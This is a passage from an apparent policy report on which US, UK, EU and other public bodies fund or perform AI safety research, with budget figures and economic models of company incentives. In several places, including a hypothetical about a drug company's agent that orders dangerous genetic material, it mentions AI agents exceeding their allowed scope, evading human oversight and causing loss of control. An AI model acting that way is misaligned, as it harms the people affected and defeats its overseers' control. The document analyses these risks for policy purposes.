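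Congress had not settled the 2027 amount by mid-November 2026. According to Gates and Szakal, the bill that the House Appropriations Committee (2026) reported in May would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million. That is slightly less than the $729.2 million the administration requested and well below the 2026 amount of $843.9 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary by the Republican majority, gives $1.1 billion for NIST, including its manufacturing and building programmes. These totals don't show either chamber's position on the centre, because NIST's request would pay for the centre's growth by cutting other laboratory work, and Congress could accept the smaller total but reject that trade-off.

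No regular spending bill for 2027 had passed when the financial year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). In mid-November, the Senate committee's chair had still not announced a date for debating its bills, and the stopgap law keeping the government open was due to expire on 11 December (The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026)). Stopgaps usually hold agencies near the previous year's funding rate, so the centre can plan on about $10 million a year until Congress passes something else.

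Even with more money, the centre could not compel anyone to act on its findings, because nobody in the federal government or at the frontier developers is legally obliged to listen to it, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. According to Transformer, the centre appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models shortly before the government imposed export controls on the model, but the results seem to have had little influence on the decision. Two of the article's sources are anonymous, though the legal point does not depend on them.

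Officials also disagree about what the centre is for. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science office (OSTP), told one House hearing in 2026 that the centre should focus on standards. In July he told another that it could "certainly benefit from more resources", and stressed that it is hard to recruit people who can test models when companies pay so much more. The new scientific posts in NIST's request pay roughly $144,000 or $169,000.

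### The National Science Foundation and the White House science office

Congress created NSF in 1950 to support basic research and education. The House Science Committee's briefing describes it as the largest federal funder of university research in computer and information science. NSF's 2026 appropriation was $8.8 billion (FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*), several hundred times what the centre receives. For 2027, the administration requested $4.0 billion, the House committee proposed $7.0 billion (University of Washington's *Report for House Commerce-Justice-Science Approps Bill Now Available*), and the Senate committee's draft kept $8.8 billion.

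The House and Senate proposals for NSF differ by $1.8 billion, far more than anyone has proposed to spend on the testing centre. If NSF's total falls, programme officers may protect established fields, which have more applicants and more defenders. In 2023, NSF launched a dedicated AI safety programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which paid university teams to study how to make systems that learn from data behave safely. But NSF runs such programmes by choice and can drop them.

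NSF cannot require a company to hand over a model, so a university team with an NSF grant may have to study whatever agents companies sell to the public, possibly months after release. The entire National Science Board, which governs NSF, has also been dismissed, according to the University of Washington.

OSTP is a coordinator. A 1976 law gives it the job of advising the President on science and technology, and it has $7.965 million a year and 33 full-time posts for all of that work. Congress normally provides the money in one account without dividing it by subject. OSTP can ask NSF and NIST to agree on priorities for agent testing, but even its entire budget would not pay for much research.

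### Defence, energy and security bodies

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the Defense Department founded in 1958, funds high-risk research for the military. It has no laboratories of its own, so companies and universities do the work. Its AI programmes have included Explainable AI, which funded research on making a system's reasoning understandable to users, and Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, which studied defences against inputs designed to fool a model. Both are safety research under the definition used here, though DARPA funded them without that label.

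DARPA's programmes usually end after a few years. This suits a search for a new testing technique, but another organisation would have to take over any test that needs regular updates for new agents. DARPA also cannot impose a test on civilian companies.

The Energy Department both funds and performs research. Its national laboratories have powerful computers and staff with security clearances. Its National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge, which few other bodies have the classified information to do. The 2020 AI law also tells the department to run a research programme that includes improving the reliability of AI methods relevant to its mission. That is closer to a safety duty than most agencies have. Because the duty is limited to the department's mission, the laboratories could more easily justify studying agents that control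 scientific equipment or power networks than agents that pay invoices.

The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems. It set up an AI Security Center in 2023 and publishes advice on deploying AI securely. Its detailed budget is classified, so the public cannot tell what it spends on AI safety research. If the NSA discovered a serious weakness in AI agents, it might be unable to publish the method it used to find it.

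The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress established in 2018, helps civilian agencies and private operators defend their networks. It can order federal civilian agencies to fix weaknesses but generally has to persuade private companies. CISA is mainly an operational agency, and much of the Department of Homeland Security's research money goes to a separate science directorate. CISA would therefore be better suited to using a good test for AI agents than to developing one.

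### Two sector regulators

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines and medical devices, including many devices that use AI. It also does some of its own research, employing engineers who study how to test those devices. Its power over software depends largely on whether the product has a medical purpose. An agent that recommends a treatment may need the FDA's permission to go on sale, but the same model usually doesn't need it to answer a hospital's supplier emails.

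The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards under a 1966 law. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet these standards, and the agency does not approve each model before sale, though it can order a recall afterwards. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. NHTSA could therefore collect good evidence on how one kind of AI system fails in real use, but it has no power to require similar reports about an AI agent that makes payments.

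| Body | Legal basis | Main role | Money for safety research | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The centre (CAISSI) | None of its own; NIST's powers | Performer | Up to $10 million in 2026 | Compel developers or agencies to act |
| Rest of NIST | NIST's founding law; 2020 AI law | Performer, standards writer | About $45 million for all AI work in 2026 | Make its standards binding |
| NSF | 1950 law | Funder | A share of $8.8 billion that NSF chooses | Run its own laboratory tests |
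| OSTP | 1976 law | Coordinator | None to speak of | Move other agencies' money |
| DARPA | Defense Department's research powers | Funder | Inside wider defence research programmes | Set rules for civilian companies |
| Energy Department | Founding law; 2020 AI law | Funder and performer | Inside wider science and security programmes | Go far outside its own mission |
| NSA | Presidential orders and statutes | Performer, adviser | Classified | Publish methods that reveal secrets |
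| CISA | 2018 law | Coordinator of cyber defence | Little research money of its own | Order most companies to fix weaknesses |
| FDA | Food and drug law | Regulator, some research | Inside its wider budget | Regulate agents with no medical purpose |
| NHTSA | 1966 vehicle safety law | Regulator, some research | Inside its vehicle safety research | Regulate AI outside vehicles |

These ten bodies get their money through six of the 12 appropriations bills. NIST, its centre, NSF and OSTP share one bill, DARPA and the NSA share the defence bill, and each of the other four is funded through a different bill. No single subcommittee could move money between all ten.

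The entries for the centre and NIST give amounts because Congress and NIST publish separate figures for AI. "Inside a wider programme" means the amount could be large, small or zero. DARPA or the Energy Department may well spend more than the centre, so the table does not show that the centre does most of the government's safety research.

### What the White House has assigned

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, comes closest to setting out a division of labour. It recommends that DARPA lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, working with the centre and NSF. Control here means keeping a system within bounds even if it does not behave as its developers intended, so it covers an agent that goes outside its scope. The plan also recommends that NIST, the Energy Department and NSF support the science of evaluating AI, and that the Energy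 Department and NSF invest in places to try out AI systems safely. Under the plan, the centre would lead the testing of frontier models for national security risks.

These assignments are sensible, and DARPA, the centre and NSF have complementary strengths. But the plan calls them "recommended policy actions", and a White House plan cannot appropriate money. Some of them have since reached a budget request. NIST's 2027 request to Congress cites the plan to justify an extra $16 million for the centre.

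It is harder to tell whether DARPA's programme has any money. The defence section of Mondaq's list for 2026 covers technology cooperation with Britain and Australia and education partnerships with military laboratories, but no interpretability programme. DARPA may not need a named item, because it can fund a new programme from its broader research accounts. The assignment establishes who should lead, but DARPA could have spent $50 million on the work or nothing. A member of Congress could settle this by asking DARPA for the programme's name, manager and obligations to date.

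On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring link the order to concern about the models' hacking abilities, the subject of the August framework. The order made pre-release testing a White House priority, and the centre's staff have since begun reporting to the White House. A team that must provide this testing service before each new model's release date may have little time left for research, including working out what a good test consists of. Agencies also have to carry out the order with what Congress has already given them.

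President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. According to the Hindustan Times, the vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Defense Department's research chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Michael oversees DARPA, a large research funder. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and the former AI czar David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government. The Hindustan Times does not mention anyone from NIST or NSF.

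The force is to examine AI risks in finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services, biosecurity and water, which largely overlaps with the work of the sector regulators. Under its reported charter, it would also study whether AI companies should have to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. It has 120 days to report to the President, so the report would be due on 1 February 2027 if that period began with the announcement. The findings are also to go to Susie Wiles, named in the charter as White House chief of staff, but President Trump replaced her with Stephen Miller after the midterm elections, according to the University of Washington.

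Neither the Hindustan Times nor Crowell & Moring mentions a budget for the force, and the White House has released few details about it. It appears to be a coordinating body with a deadline. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that it had no lasting strategy backed by Congress. That is a fair criticism of the force as a possible owner of research, though it could still recommend an owner when it reports in four months. Its members are senior enough to get agencies to cooperate, which earlier coordinators often struggled to do.

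### Running the agent test through the map

The agent test divides into four parts, and the map shows who could take on each.

| Part of the task | Who could do it or pay for it | Who must |
|---|---|---|
| Work out how many runs a test needs and what they prove | NSF or DARPA, through outside researchers | Nobody by name |
| Build realistic copies of workplaces and test new agents in them | The centre; Energy Department laboratories for secret work | Nobody by name |
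| Define the scope for a particular use | The FDA, NHTSA and other regulators | Regulators, where their own rules require it |
| Publish the method and keep it current | NIST | NIST has only a general duty to support AI standards |

Cost is not the main obstacle. NIST has requested $16.053 million for 34 posts, including computing, contracts and equipment, or about $470,000 a post. Because hiring takes time, it expects those posts to provide 25 full-time years of work in 2027, at about $640,000 per year of work. A team of ten would therefore cost between $4.7 million and $6.4 million a year, assuming agent testing costs about as much per person as the centre's other work. It could cost more, since replicas of workplaces are expensive to build.

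The team would take up about half of the centre's present budget, and the centre would have to drop much of its work on hacking, chemical and biological threats and Chinese models. If Congress granted the full request, the share would fall to about a fifth. The same team would take up less than a tenth of 1% of NSF's 2026 appropriation. NSF can easily afford the research but has no early access to agents, while the centre has suitable staff and agreements with developers but little money to spare.

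NSF could pay for the statistics, the centre could build and run the trials, and NIST could publish the result, in a collaboration much like the DARPA-led programme proposed in the Action Plan. But the plan does not require them to choose this problem over others in interpretability or robustness.

The centre could also meet its targets without touching the problem. NIST proposes to measure the new money by the number of evaluation reports that the centre publishes on frontier models, with eight in 2027 if Congress provides the increase and four if it does not. Eight reports on hacking ability would count as full success. (The White House's request to stop publishing makes even that target doubtful.)

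Demand for a test is also growing outside government. Six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September, promising controls to prevent models from "hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems" and an independent auditor to check that the controls work. An auditor would need a way to measure whether an agent had gone outside its scope. The signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, so they may design the test that their own auditors use.

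No agency, therefore, has a duty to produce the general method or money reserved for it. If a House committee asked next year why no common test existed, NIST's director could answer for the centre's reports and Clayton for the force's recommendations, but neither would have failed to do anything Congress had told him to do.

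## How Britain, the European Union and other governments divide the work

Britain has come closer than the United States to giving one public body the job of AI safety research. UK AISI has its own line in a published spending plan to 2030. At $1.34 to the pound, its planned budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million that the US testing centre receives each year. The European Union supervises AI developers through one office and decides which research to fund through a separate process. Most other governments' safety institutes are smaller.

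### The UK's AI Security Institute

The British Treasury sets several years of departmental budgets at once in a spending review. The 2025 review gave UK AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the institute's ministry, published the yearly amounts that October. DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, and explained in a footnote that the later amounts reflected activity "to maintain current operations".

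The drop from £66 million to £60 million is a 9% cut, and a flat budget buys less each year as pay and prices rise. At 2% inflation, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy about as much as £57 million in 2026/27.

The October 2026 Budget added £120 million to UK AISI's funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't give a period for this money, although it says the AI Economics Institute will receive £23 million over three years. If UK AISI spreads the £120 million over the last three years of the published plan, its budget will rise to £100 million a year. If it has to spend everything in one year, its budget will triple and then fall back to £60 million. A research team could hire permanent staff with three years of higher funding but would struggle to do so with a one-year increase.

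A separate line in a British spending plan makes a cut visible but does little to prevent one. Parliament approves a limit for each department, and ministers mostly decide how to divide the money within it. DSIT called its figures a guide and kept the right to move money out of work that was not delivering. DSIT no longer exists, and the Cabinet Office took over UK AISI in July, so readers will have to check the Cabinet Office's accounts to see what the institute actually received in 2026/27.

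UK AISI has no statute of its own. Ministers set its mandate and can rewrite it. In February 2025 they changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and narrowed its focus. Developers give it access to their models by agreement. It has capable staff, a visible budget and a minister who answers for it, so it meets more of the four-part test of ownership than any of the ten American bodies. It is weakest on duty, because it would break no law if it never produced a general test for AI agents.

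The minister is Kanishka Narayan, who attends cabinet and holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the new business and science department, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The July reorganisation also created an AI Taskforce at the centre of government to direct AI strategy. In September the government appointed Jade Leung vice-chair of UK AISI and security adviser to the taskforce (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). Holding both roles lets her take the institute's findings directly to the people who set policy.

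Several people close to the institute disliked the reorganisation. Raconteur reports that Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, and that the former government AI adviser Matt Clifford called the change "a big mistake". The Institute for Government, a think tank, puts the upfront cost of each new department at at least £15 million, a quarter of what UK AISI was due to spend in a year. These were early predictions, and counting departures from the institute would help test them. The move does not seem to have cost the institute money, since the £120 million came three months later.

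### UKRI, ARIA and the regulators

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the main public funder of British research and the closest counterpart to NSF. It has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, or about £400 million a year, more than six times UK AISI's planned budget. One of its six priorities is "championing responsible and trustworthy AI". UKRI's announcement gives amounts for cloud computing (up to £250 million) and AI-enabled science (up to £137 million) but not for that priority. The strategy is consistent with spending £4 million a year on it, which is 1% of the total, or about £67 million, which is an equal sixth and slightly more than UK AISI was due to receive.

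Ministers also can't simply order UKRI to fund a particular project on agent testing. Under the Haldane principle, which Parliament wrote into law in 2017, ministers set broad priorities and budgets while researchers judge individual proposals. This protects good science from political fashion, but it also means that shared safety research has to compete with all other computing proposals, many of which are easier to evaluate. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the research council most relevant to AI, was allocated £640 million for all its subjects in 2025/26 (DSIT, 2025).

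The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds riskier work. Parliament created it in 2022 and allowed it to back projects with a high chance of failure. Its programme directors have wide freedom to choose subjects, and one of them launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme on mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. DSIT planned to raise ARIA's budget from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30.

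The energy agent from the earlier example, which plans output for a power network, can illustrate the idea behind Safeguarded AI. Researchers would build a mathematical model of the network. Engineers would then write down the conditions that any schedule must meet, such as never overloading a line. The AI system would have to submit its schedule with a proof that, within the model, the chance of breaking a condition stays below a set limit. A much simpler program would check the proof and block the schedule if the proof failed.

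A working version of Safeguarded AI would give stronger evidence than 300 clean test runs, because the proof would cover every case in the model. But the guarantee depends on how accurate the model is. Power networks obey known physics, whereas nobody has a comparable model of the office where the payments agent works, with its invoices, suppliers and staff. Safeguarded AI is therefore a bet on one approach, and ARIA is free to end the programme.

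In Britain, sector regulators handle most AI risks in their own fields. In 2023 the government asked them to apply a common set of principles rather than creating an AI regulator. It followed in 2024 with £10 million to help them develop AI research and tools, a small sum to share among regulators of medicines, finance, energy, communications and data protection. Four of them, including the financial conduct regulator, coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which they set up voluntarily. The medicines and energy regulators are not members. UKRI helps a little by paying for research fellows who work inside the forum and at Ofcom, the communications regulator.

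In the July reorganisation, the business and science department took over AI regulation and research funding, and the culture department took over online safety, Verdict reported. Britain's main research funder therefore now answers to a different department from UK AISI, the main body doing AI safety research in Britain. Narayan's joint post connects the two departments. Mark Boost, who runs a cloud computing company, told ITPro that an AI minister with cabinet authority could break down barriers between departments, but he also warned that any restructuring would cause friction (*AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*).

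Risks that fall between the regulators go mostly to UK AISI, by habit more than by law. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 12 October 2026) describes how the government would handle some of them. UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Ministers would also explore using a cyber security bill to protect hospitals and utilities from systems that evade human oversight, and look at how companies might report near misses. These reports could be very useful to researchers because they show how agents fail outside a laboratory. So far these are plans to consider measures, and the Cabinet Office left the details for later talks with parliamentarians and operators.

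### New institutions, risk by risk

The British government announced most of its AI security package on 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the package to growing concern after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models caused security incidents during testing. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

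| Recipient | Public money announced | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £120 million | Test new AI systems, do research and develop technical standards |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Use AI to detect biological threats and speed up vaccines and treatments |
| Other biosecurity work | £65 million | Strengthen disease surveillance and develop countermeasures |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Use AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy |
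| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Develop AI agents for cyber defence, with a £25 million fund for British firms |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents |

*Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade association techUK, puts the AI security money at "£415m+". The top five rows add up to exactly £415 million. The agentic security unit is not on techUK's list. It comes from the Budget itself, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported.

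Only part of this money will pay for AI safety research. UK AISI's £120 million, 29% of the £415 million, clearly will. The vulnerability centre and the Cyber Shield mainly use AI to defend computers. That can limit the harm from a hostile AI system, but it will not help researchers explain why the system behaved as it did. The biosecurity lab is harder to classify, because an early-warning system for disease is useful whether a pathogen came from an AI-assisted attack or an animal. Some safety work may also be funded from outside the £415 million. The Treasury added £60 million to a procurement scheme that covers both healthcare and AI security, without saying how much each would get.

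In *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, Reid (2026) concluded that the government's AI strategy was to form institutions outside existing departments. That describes the biosecurity lab well, since it will be an independent non-profit organisation. It fits the cyber projects less well, because the vulnerability centre will be part of the NCSC, which had also announced the Cyber Shield in May, according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). Each of these projects deals with one kind of risk.

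A body that works only on biological threats avoids the weakness Biber found in agencies with several goals, which put their larger job first. It can hire people with rare skills, and a separate budget makes it easier to notice if ministers lose interest. techUK supports a specialised organisation because AI biosecurity is such a specific field. Britain's existing agencies for human and animal health and its defence laboratory will work with the lab under a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, which should reduce the risk that they ignore one another.

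But new bodies also split responsibility in new ways. Suppose a drug company allows an AI agent to read research papers, and the agent instead orders dangerous genetic material from a supplier. UK AISI would want to know why the agent went beyond what it was allowed to do. The agentic security unit would investigate the incident, and the NCSC would help if the agent had hacked the supplier's ordering system. Health officials would have to find the material, perhaps with tools from the biosecurity lab. Each organisation has a sensible part in the response. The general test that might have caught the agent beforehand is still most naturally UK AISI's job, but the package does not specifically assign it to anyone.

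The package probably closes several gaps in defence and response. It does less for research on problems common to all these risks, except through the extra money for UK AISI. Creating an institution for each risk works best for risks that ministers can already identify. A problem without an institution may not get one until it causes an incident. The new bodies may also compete with UK AISI for the same specialists.

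### What the company credits buy

The biosecurity lab's backers advertise up to £300 million, but two-thirds of this is in kind. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Stan (2026) also stresses that the companies are not giving cash, in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*.

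A credit lets the lab use a company's models without paying the listed price, which is usually higher than the extra cost to the company of running them. To use an invented figure, if running a model cost 40p for every £1 of listed price, £200 million of credits would cost the two companies £80 million. The credits could also be worth less than £200 million to the lab if it received more than it would have chosen to buy. A budget official should therefore record the credits separately from the £100 million of public money.

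Credits also cannot cover a virologist's salary or laboratory equipment, so the lab will have to pay for those from its public grant or from the philanthropic money the government hopes to attract. If the lab builds its methods around two companies' models, switching may be expensive when the credits run out. Google DeepMind and the British company Basecamp Research have also offered to collaborate and provide models, which could reduce this dependence.

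The companies contribute trusted access to their models, which the government might not be able to buy. Developers restrict some of their models' biological abilities because attackers could misuse them, so this access could matter more to the lab than the discount. The conflict of interest is also milder than it would be at UK AISI, because the lab will mostly use the models to fight disease, while UK AISI has to judge whether they are dangerous. It would become serious if the lab found that a sponsor's model made an attack easier and had to decide whether to publish the finding.

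Clifford, who had criticised the July reorganisation, praised the new lab. He now leads international affairs at Anthropic, so his praise is not independent evidence that the arrangement is good.

The lab's structure does not make clear who will be accountable for its results. The Cabinet Office promised a scientific advisory committee but named no director, site or start date. The government wants the lab to work as fast as a company, and an independent body can work faster than a ministry. But Parliament will still need someone to question about the £100 million, and an advisory committee cannot fill that role.

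### The European Union

The European Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, inside its digital department. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission sole power to supervise general-purpose AI models, which it does through the office. From August 2026, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give the AI Office a legal means of getting access to models, which UK AISI lacks. National authorities supervise most uses of AI, such as a hospital's diagnostic software.

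The AI Office is mainly a regulator, but it can buy technical help. In 2025 it advertised contracts worth about €9 million for assessing risks such as biological misuse and loss of control. Larger research grants come from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, which DSIT values at more than £80 billion.

Several bodies share the decision on whether Horizon Europe funds AI safety research. The European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt the law that sets the programme's broad fields and total budget, and they approve the money each year. The Commission drafts work programmes, which list the subjects open for bids and the money for each, and delegates from the member states vote on the drafts. Outside experts score the proposals submitted to each call. Safety research gets its own money only if someone puts it into a work programme, as happened in 2024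 with a call on explainable and robust AI. The European Research Council, which is part of Horizon Europe, can also fund a safety project if a researcher proposes one.

The AI Office can influence these choices, because it has a unit for AI research and belongs to the department that handles many of the digital calls. But Horizon Europe is slow for a field in which developers release new models every few months. The Commission has to write a call well before the deadline for bids, and it aims to sign grants within eight months after that deadline. A project on agent testing could therefore begin with agents that companies have already replaced.

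The EU's spending on AI safety research is harder to establish. The Commission has long aimed to put €1 billion a year into AI through Horizon Europe and its Digital Europe programme. The law behind Horizon Europe sets aside no share of this for safety, so a good estimate would require reading the funded projects one by one and deciding which count. A project on explainable medical AI, for example, might count under a broad definition of safety but not a narrow one.

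The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, does research for the Commission's policy departments. It opened a centre in 2023 to study the algorithms of large online platforms, and its staff support the AI Office. It could develop a test for AI agents and pass it directly to the officials who supervise developers. However, it also works on subjects as varied as crops, earthquakes and nuclear safety, and AI has to compete with them for resources.

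EU decisions also partly determine what safety research British universities do, because those universities can bid for Horizon Europe grants. DSIT planned to spend £2.1 billion on EU programmes in 2026/27, about 35 times UK AISI's planned budget for that year, though most of that spending has nothing to do with AI and some pays for satellites. Horizon Europe ends in 2027, and DSIT warned that the budget and scope of its successor depend on negotiations between the Commission, the Parliament and member states.

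Member states also fund research themselves. In 2025, France grouped several existing public bodies into a national institute for AI evaluation and security, without creating a new legal entity. This avoided the cost of a new organisation, but the bodies kept their separate budgets and other duties.

### Seven other governments

Most safety institutes elsewhere, like Britain's, have no statute of their own. The main exception is South Korea, whose AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for a safety research institute. The institutes differ more in whether they fund outside researchers. Canada supports university researchers through the research organisation CIFAR, while Japan's institute concentrates on testing and guidance. India allocates about 0.2% of its national AI programme's budget to "safe and trusted AI".

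The amounts below are from the original announcements, so later budgets may differ. A dash means the table gives no figure, though the government may well have published one.

| Country | Host body | Legal basis | Announced budget | Funds outside research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Federal industry department | None of its own | C$50 million over five years | Yes, through CIFAR |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None of its own | – | Not its main role |
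| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | None of its own | S$50 million for the whole centre | Yes, through the centre's grants |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | AI Basic Act | – | Mainly does its own research |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics and IT ministry | None of its own | About 205 million rupees for safe and trusted AI | Yes, through projects at universities |
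| Australia | Federal industry and science department | None of its own | A$29.9 million | Set up mainly to test and advise |
| China | A network of universities and research institutes | None of its own | – | Members mainly do their own research |

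## What companies and private funders pay for, and what they leave out

Public budgets for AI safety research look small beside what a single company spends on computing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported $8.95 billion of computing and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). One per cent of that is about $90 million, more than UK AISI's original planned budget for all of 2026/27. Companies can easily afford to fund safety research, but they have strong reasons to fund only some kinds of it, so the case for public funding depends on the kind of research.

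### What a developer gains from safety research

Frontier developers invest in safety when it makes their products better. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of hallucination, in which a model presents invented claims as fact. Banks and other cautious customers hesitate to use an unreliable model for important work, so the first developer to solve the problem could win their business. Similarly, a firm using the payments agent that splits a £15,000 payment in two would probably notice, complain and perhaps buy a different agent. Trout therefore expects competition to produce a lot of research on frequent accidents that hurt customers.

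Liability gives developers another reason to prevent harm, but a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the expected cost to the company is at most $2 billion, so it has at most a tenth of the incentive it would have if it could pay in full. Insurance may not cover the rest. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic told investors it might be unable to insure against damages from a catastrophe.

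Customers also put little pressure on developers to prevent rare disasters. A buyer can compare the everyday mistakes of two models, but can't easily tell which is less likely to cause a catastrophe that has never happened. If one did happen, the public might blame the whole industry, as it did with nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Careful developers would then share the damage from a careless developer's accident, and each has some reason to rely on the others' caution.

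### Why companies underfund the rest

Rivals can use a published safety method without paying for it. Agencies face a similar public-good problem, but competition makes it worse for companies. A medicines regulator loses nothing when a bank supervisor copies its statistics, but a developer that helps a rival make a safer product may lose customers to that rival. Trout notes that economists find such spillovers more often with algorithms and other intangible assets than with physical ones.

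Exploratory research also costs a lot before anyone knows whether it will work. Developers already refine reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers they prefer. Each refinement should improve the next product a little. Finding a new way to build AI systems that makes them provably safe could take years and fail. It would also cost the same whether the developer later served a thousand customers or a million. Trout infers that companies do too little exploratory work, though he does not measure the shortfall.

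A developer might pay for a safety team and still refuse to wait for its results, because delaying a release can cost far more than the research. Anthropic told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $2.7 billion a month. If a new model raised revenue by 10%, releasing it a month late would cost about $270 million. The ten-person agent-testing team described earlier would cost at most $6.4 million a year.

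Trout argues that young companies with demanding investors are likely to fear falling behind a rival more than they fear a rare accident. He cites press reports of developers rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, or running them after release. Companies do sometimes slow down. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. When the examples of such research included biased decisions, about the same share wanted a higher priority, but fewer chose "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are the most neglected.

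The survey records opinions, not spending, so it is only indirect evidence. Trout works for an AI insurance company and proposes compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes, so he has an interest in finding a market failure. But his argument about spillovers is standard economics, and he concedes that insurers would not fund speculative new ways of building AI.

### A model of ordinary accidents

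Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, suggests that the market may underfund even safety work with commercial value. He models one company that provides a language model to at least two competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each agency over a fee. The agencies, which bear the cost of any accidents, can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

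An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

*c* = *a* + *b*/*n*^β,

where *n* is the effective amount of safety data, *a* is the cost that would remain after perfect training, *b* is the size of the penalty for imperfect training, and β measures how fast extra data reduces that penalty. If β is 1/2, for example, the agency needs four times as much data to halve the penalty.

In the model, competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, so part of its gain comes at their expense. The provider may spend too little, because it pays for its training before it negotiates the fees, and the agencies keep some of the benefit. As a simplified example, if fees return 40 cents of every dollar of benefit, the provider will stop once another dollar of training creates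 less than $2.50 of benefit. In the model, a legal minimum for safety raises investment, but a strict one reduces profits and could drive the provider out of the market.

The underinvestment would shrink if the provider could collect more of the benefit through its fees. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety training does not make the model less useful, and the results could change without that assumption. Earlier work by Laufer and colleagues found that weak regulation could backfire, using a different cost formula and without directly modeling competition among the businesses. Tsoy covers frequent, low-impact errors and leaves out catastrophes, so a legislator can't use his results to estimate how much companies will spend on preventing catastrophes.

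### A model of who should give up computing power

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers the risk of a catastrophe in which humans permanently lose control over AI. He asks where a developer should find the computing power if a regulator requires more safety research. The developer starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research (which makes models more powerful), 45% in serving customers and 5% in safety research. Over 18 months, it moves from an AI system that can automate coding to one that outperforms top experts. The regulator tries to make a catastrophe less likely without reducing service to customers too much or delaying any advance by more than 12 months.

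Taking computing from customers reduces their service immediately. Taking it from capability research delays better models, as well as the day when that research is finished and customers can use its computers. The better choice therefore depends on how much computing customers could use once the research is finished. If they could use 95% of the total, the computing should come from them now, but if they could use no more than their original 45%, some should come from capability research as well. In Gan's main example, the better choice changes at 63.5%.

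In the same example, raising the safety share from 5% to about 15% by reducing the customers' share cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Doing more of the safety work early cuts it to 51%. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and based the assumed effectiveness of safety research on the same source. If the chance starts at 25%, early safety work reduces it to 14%.

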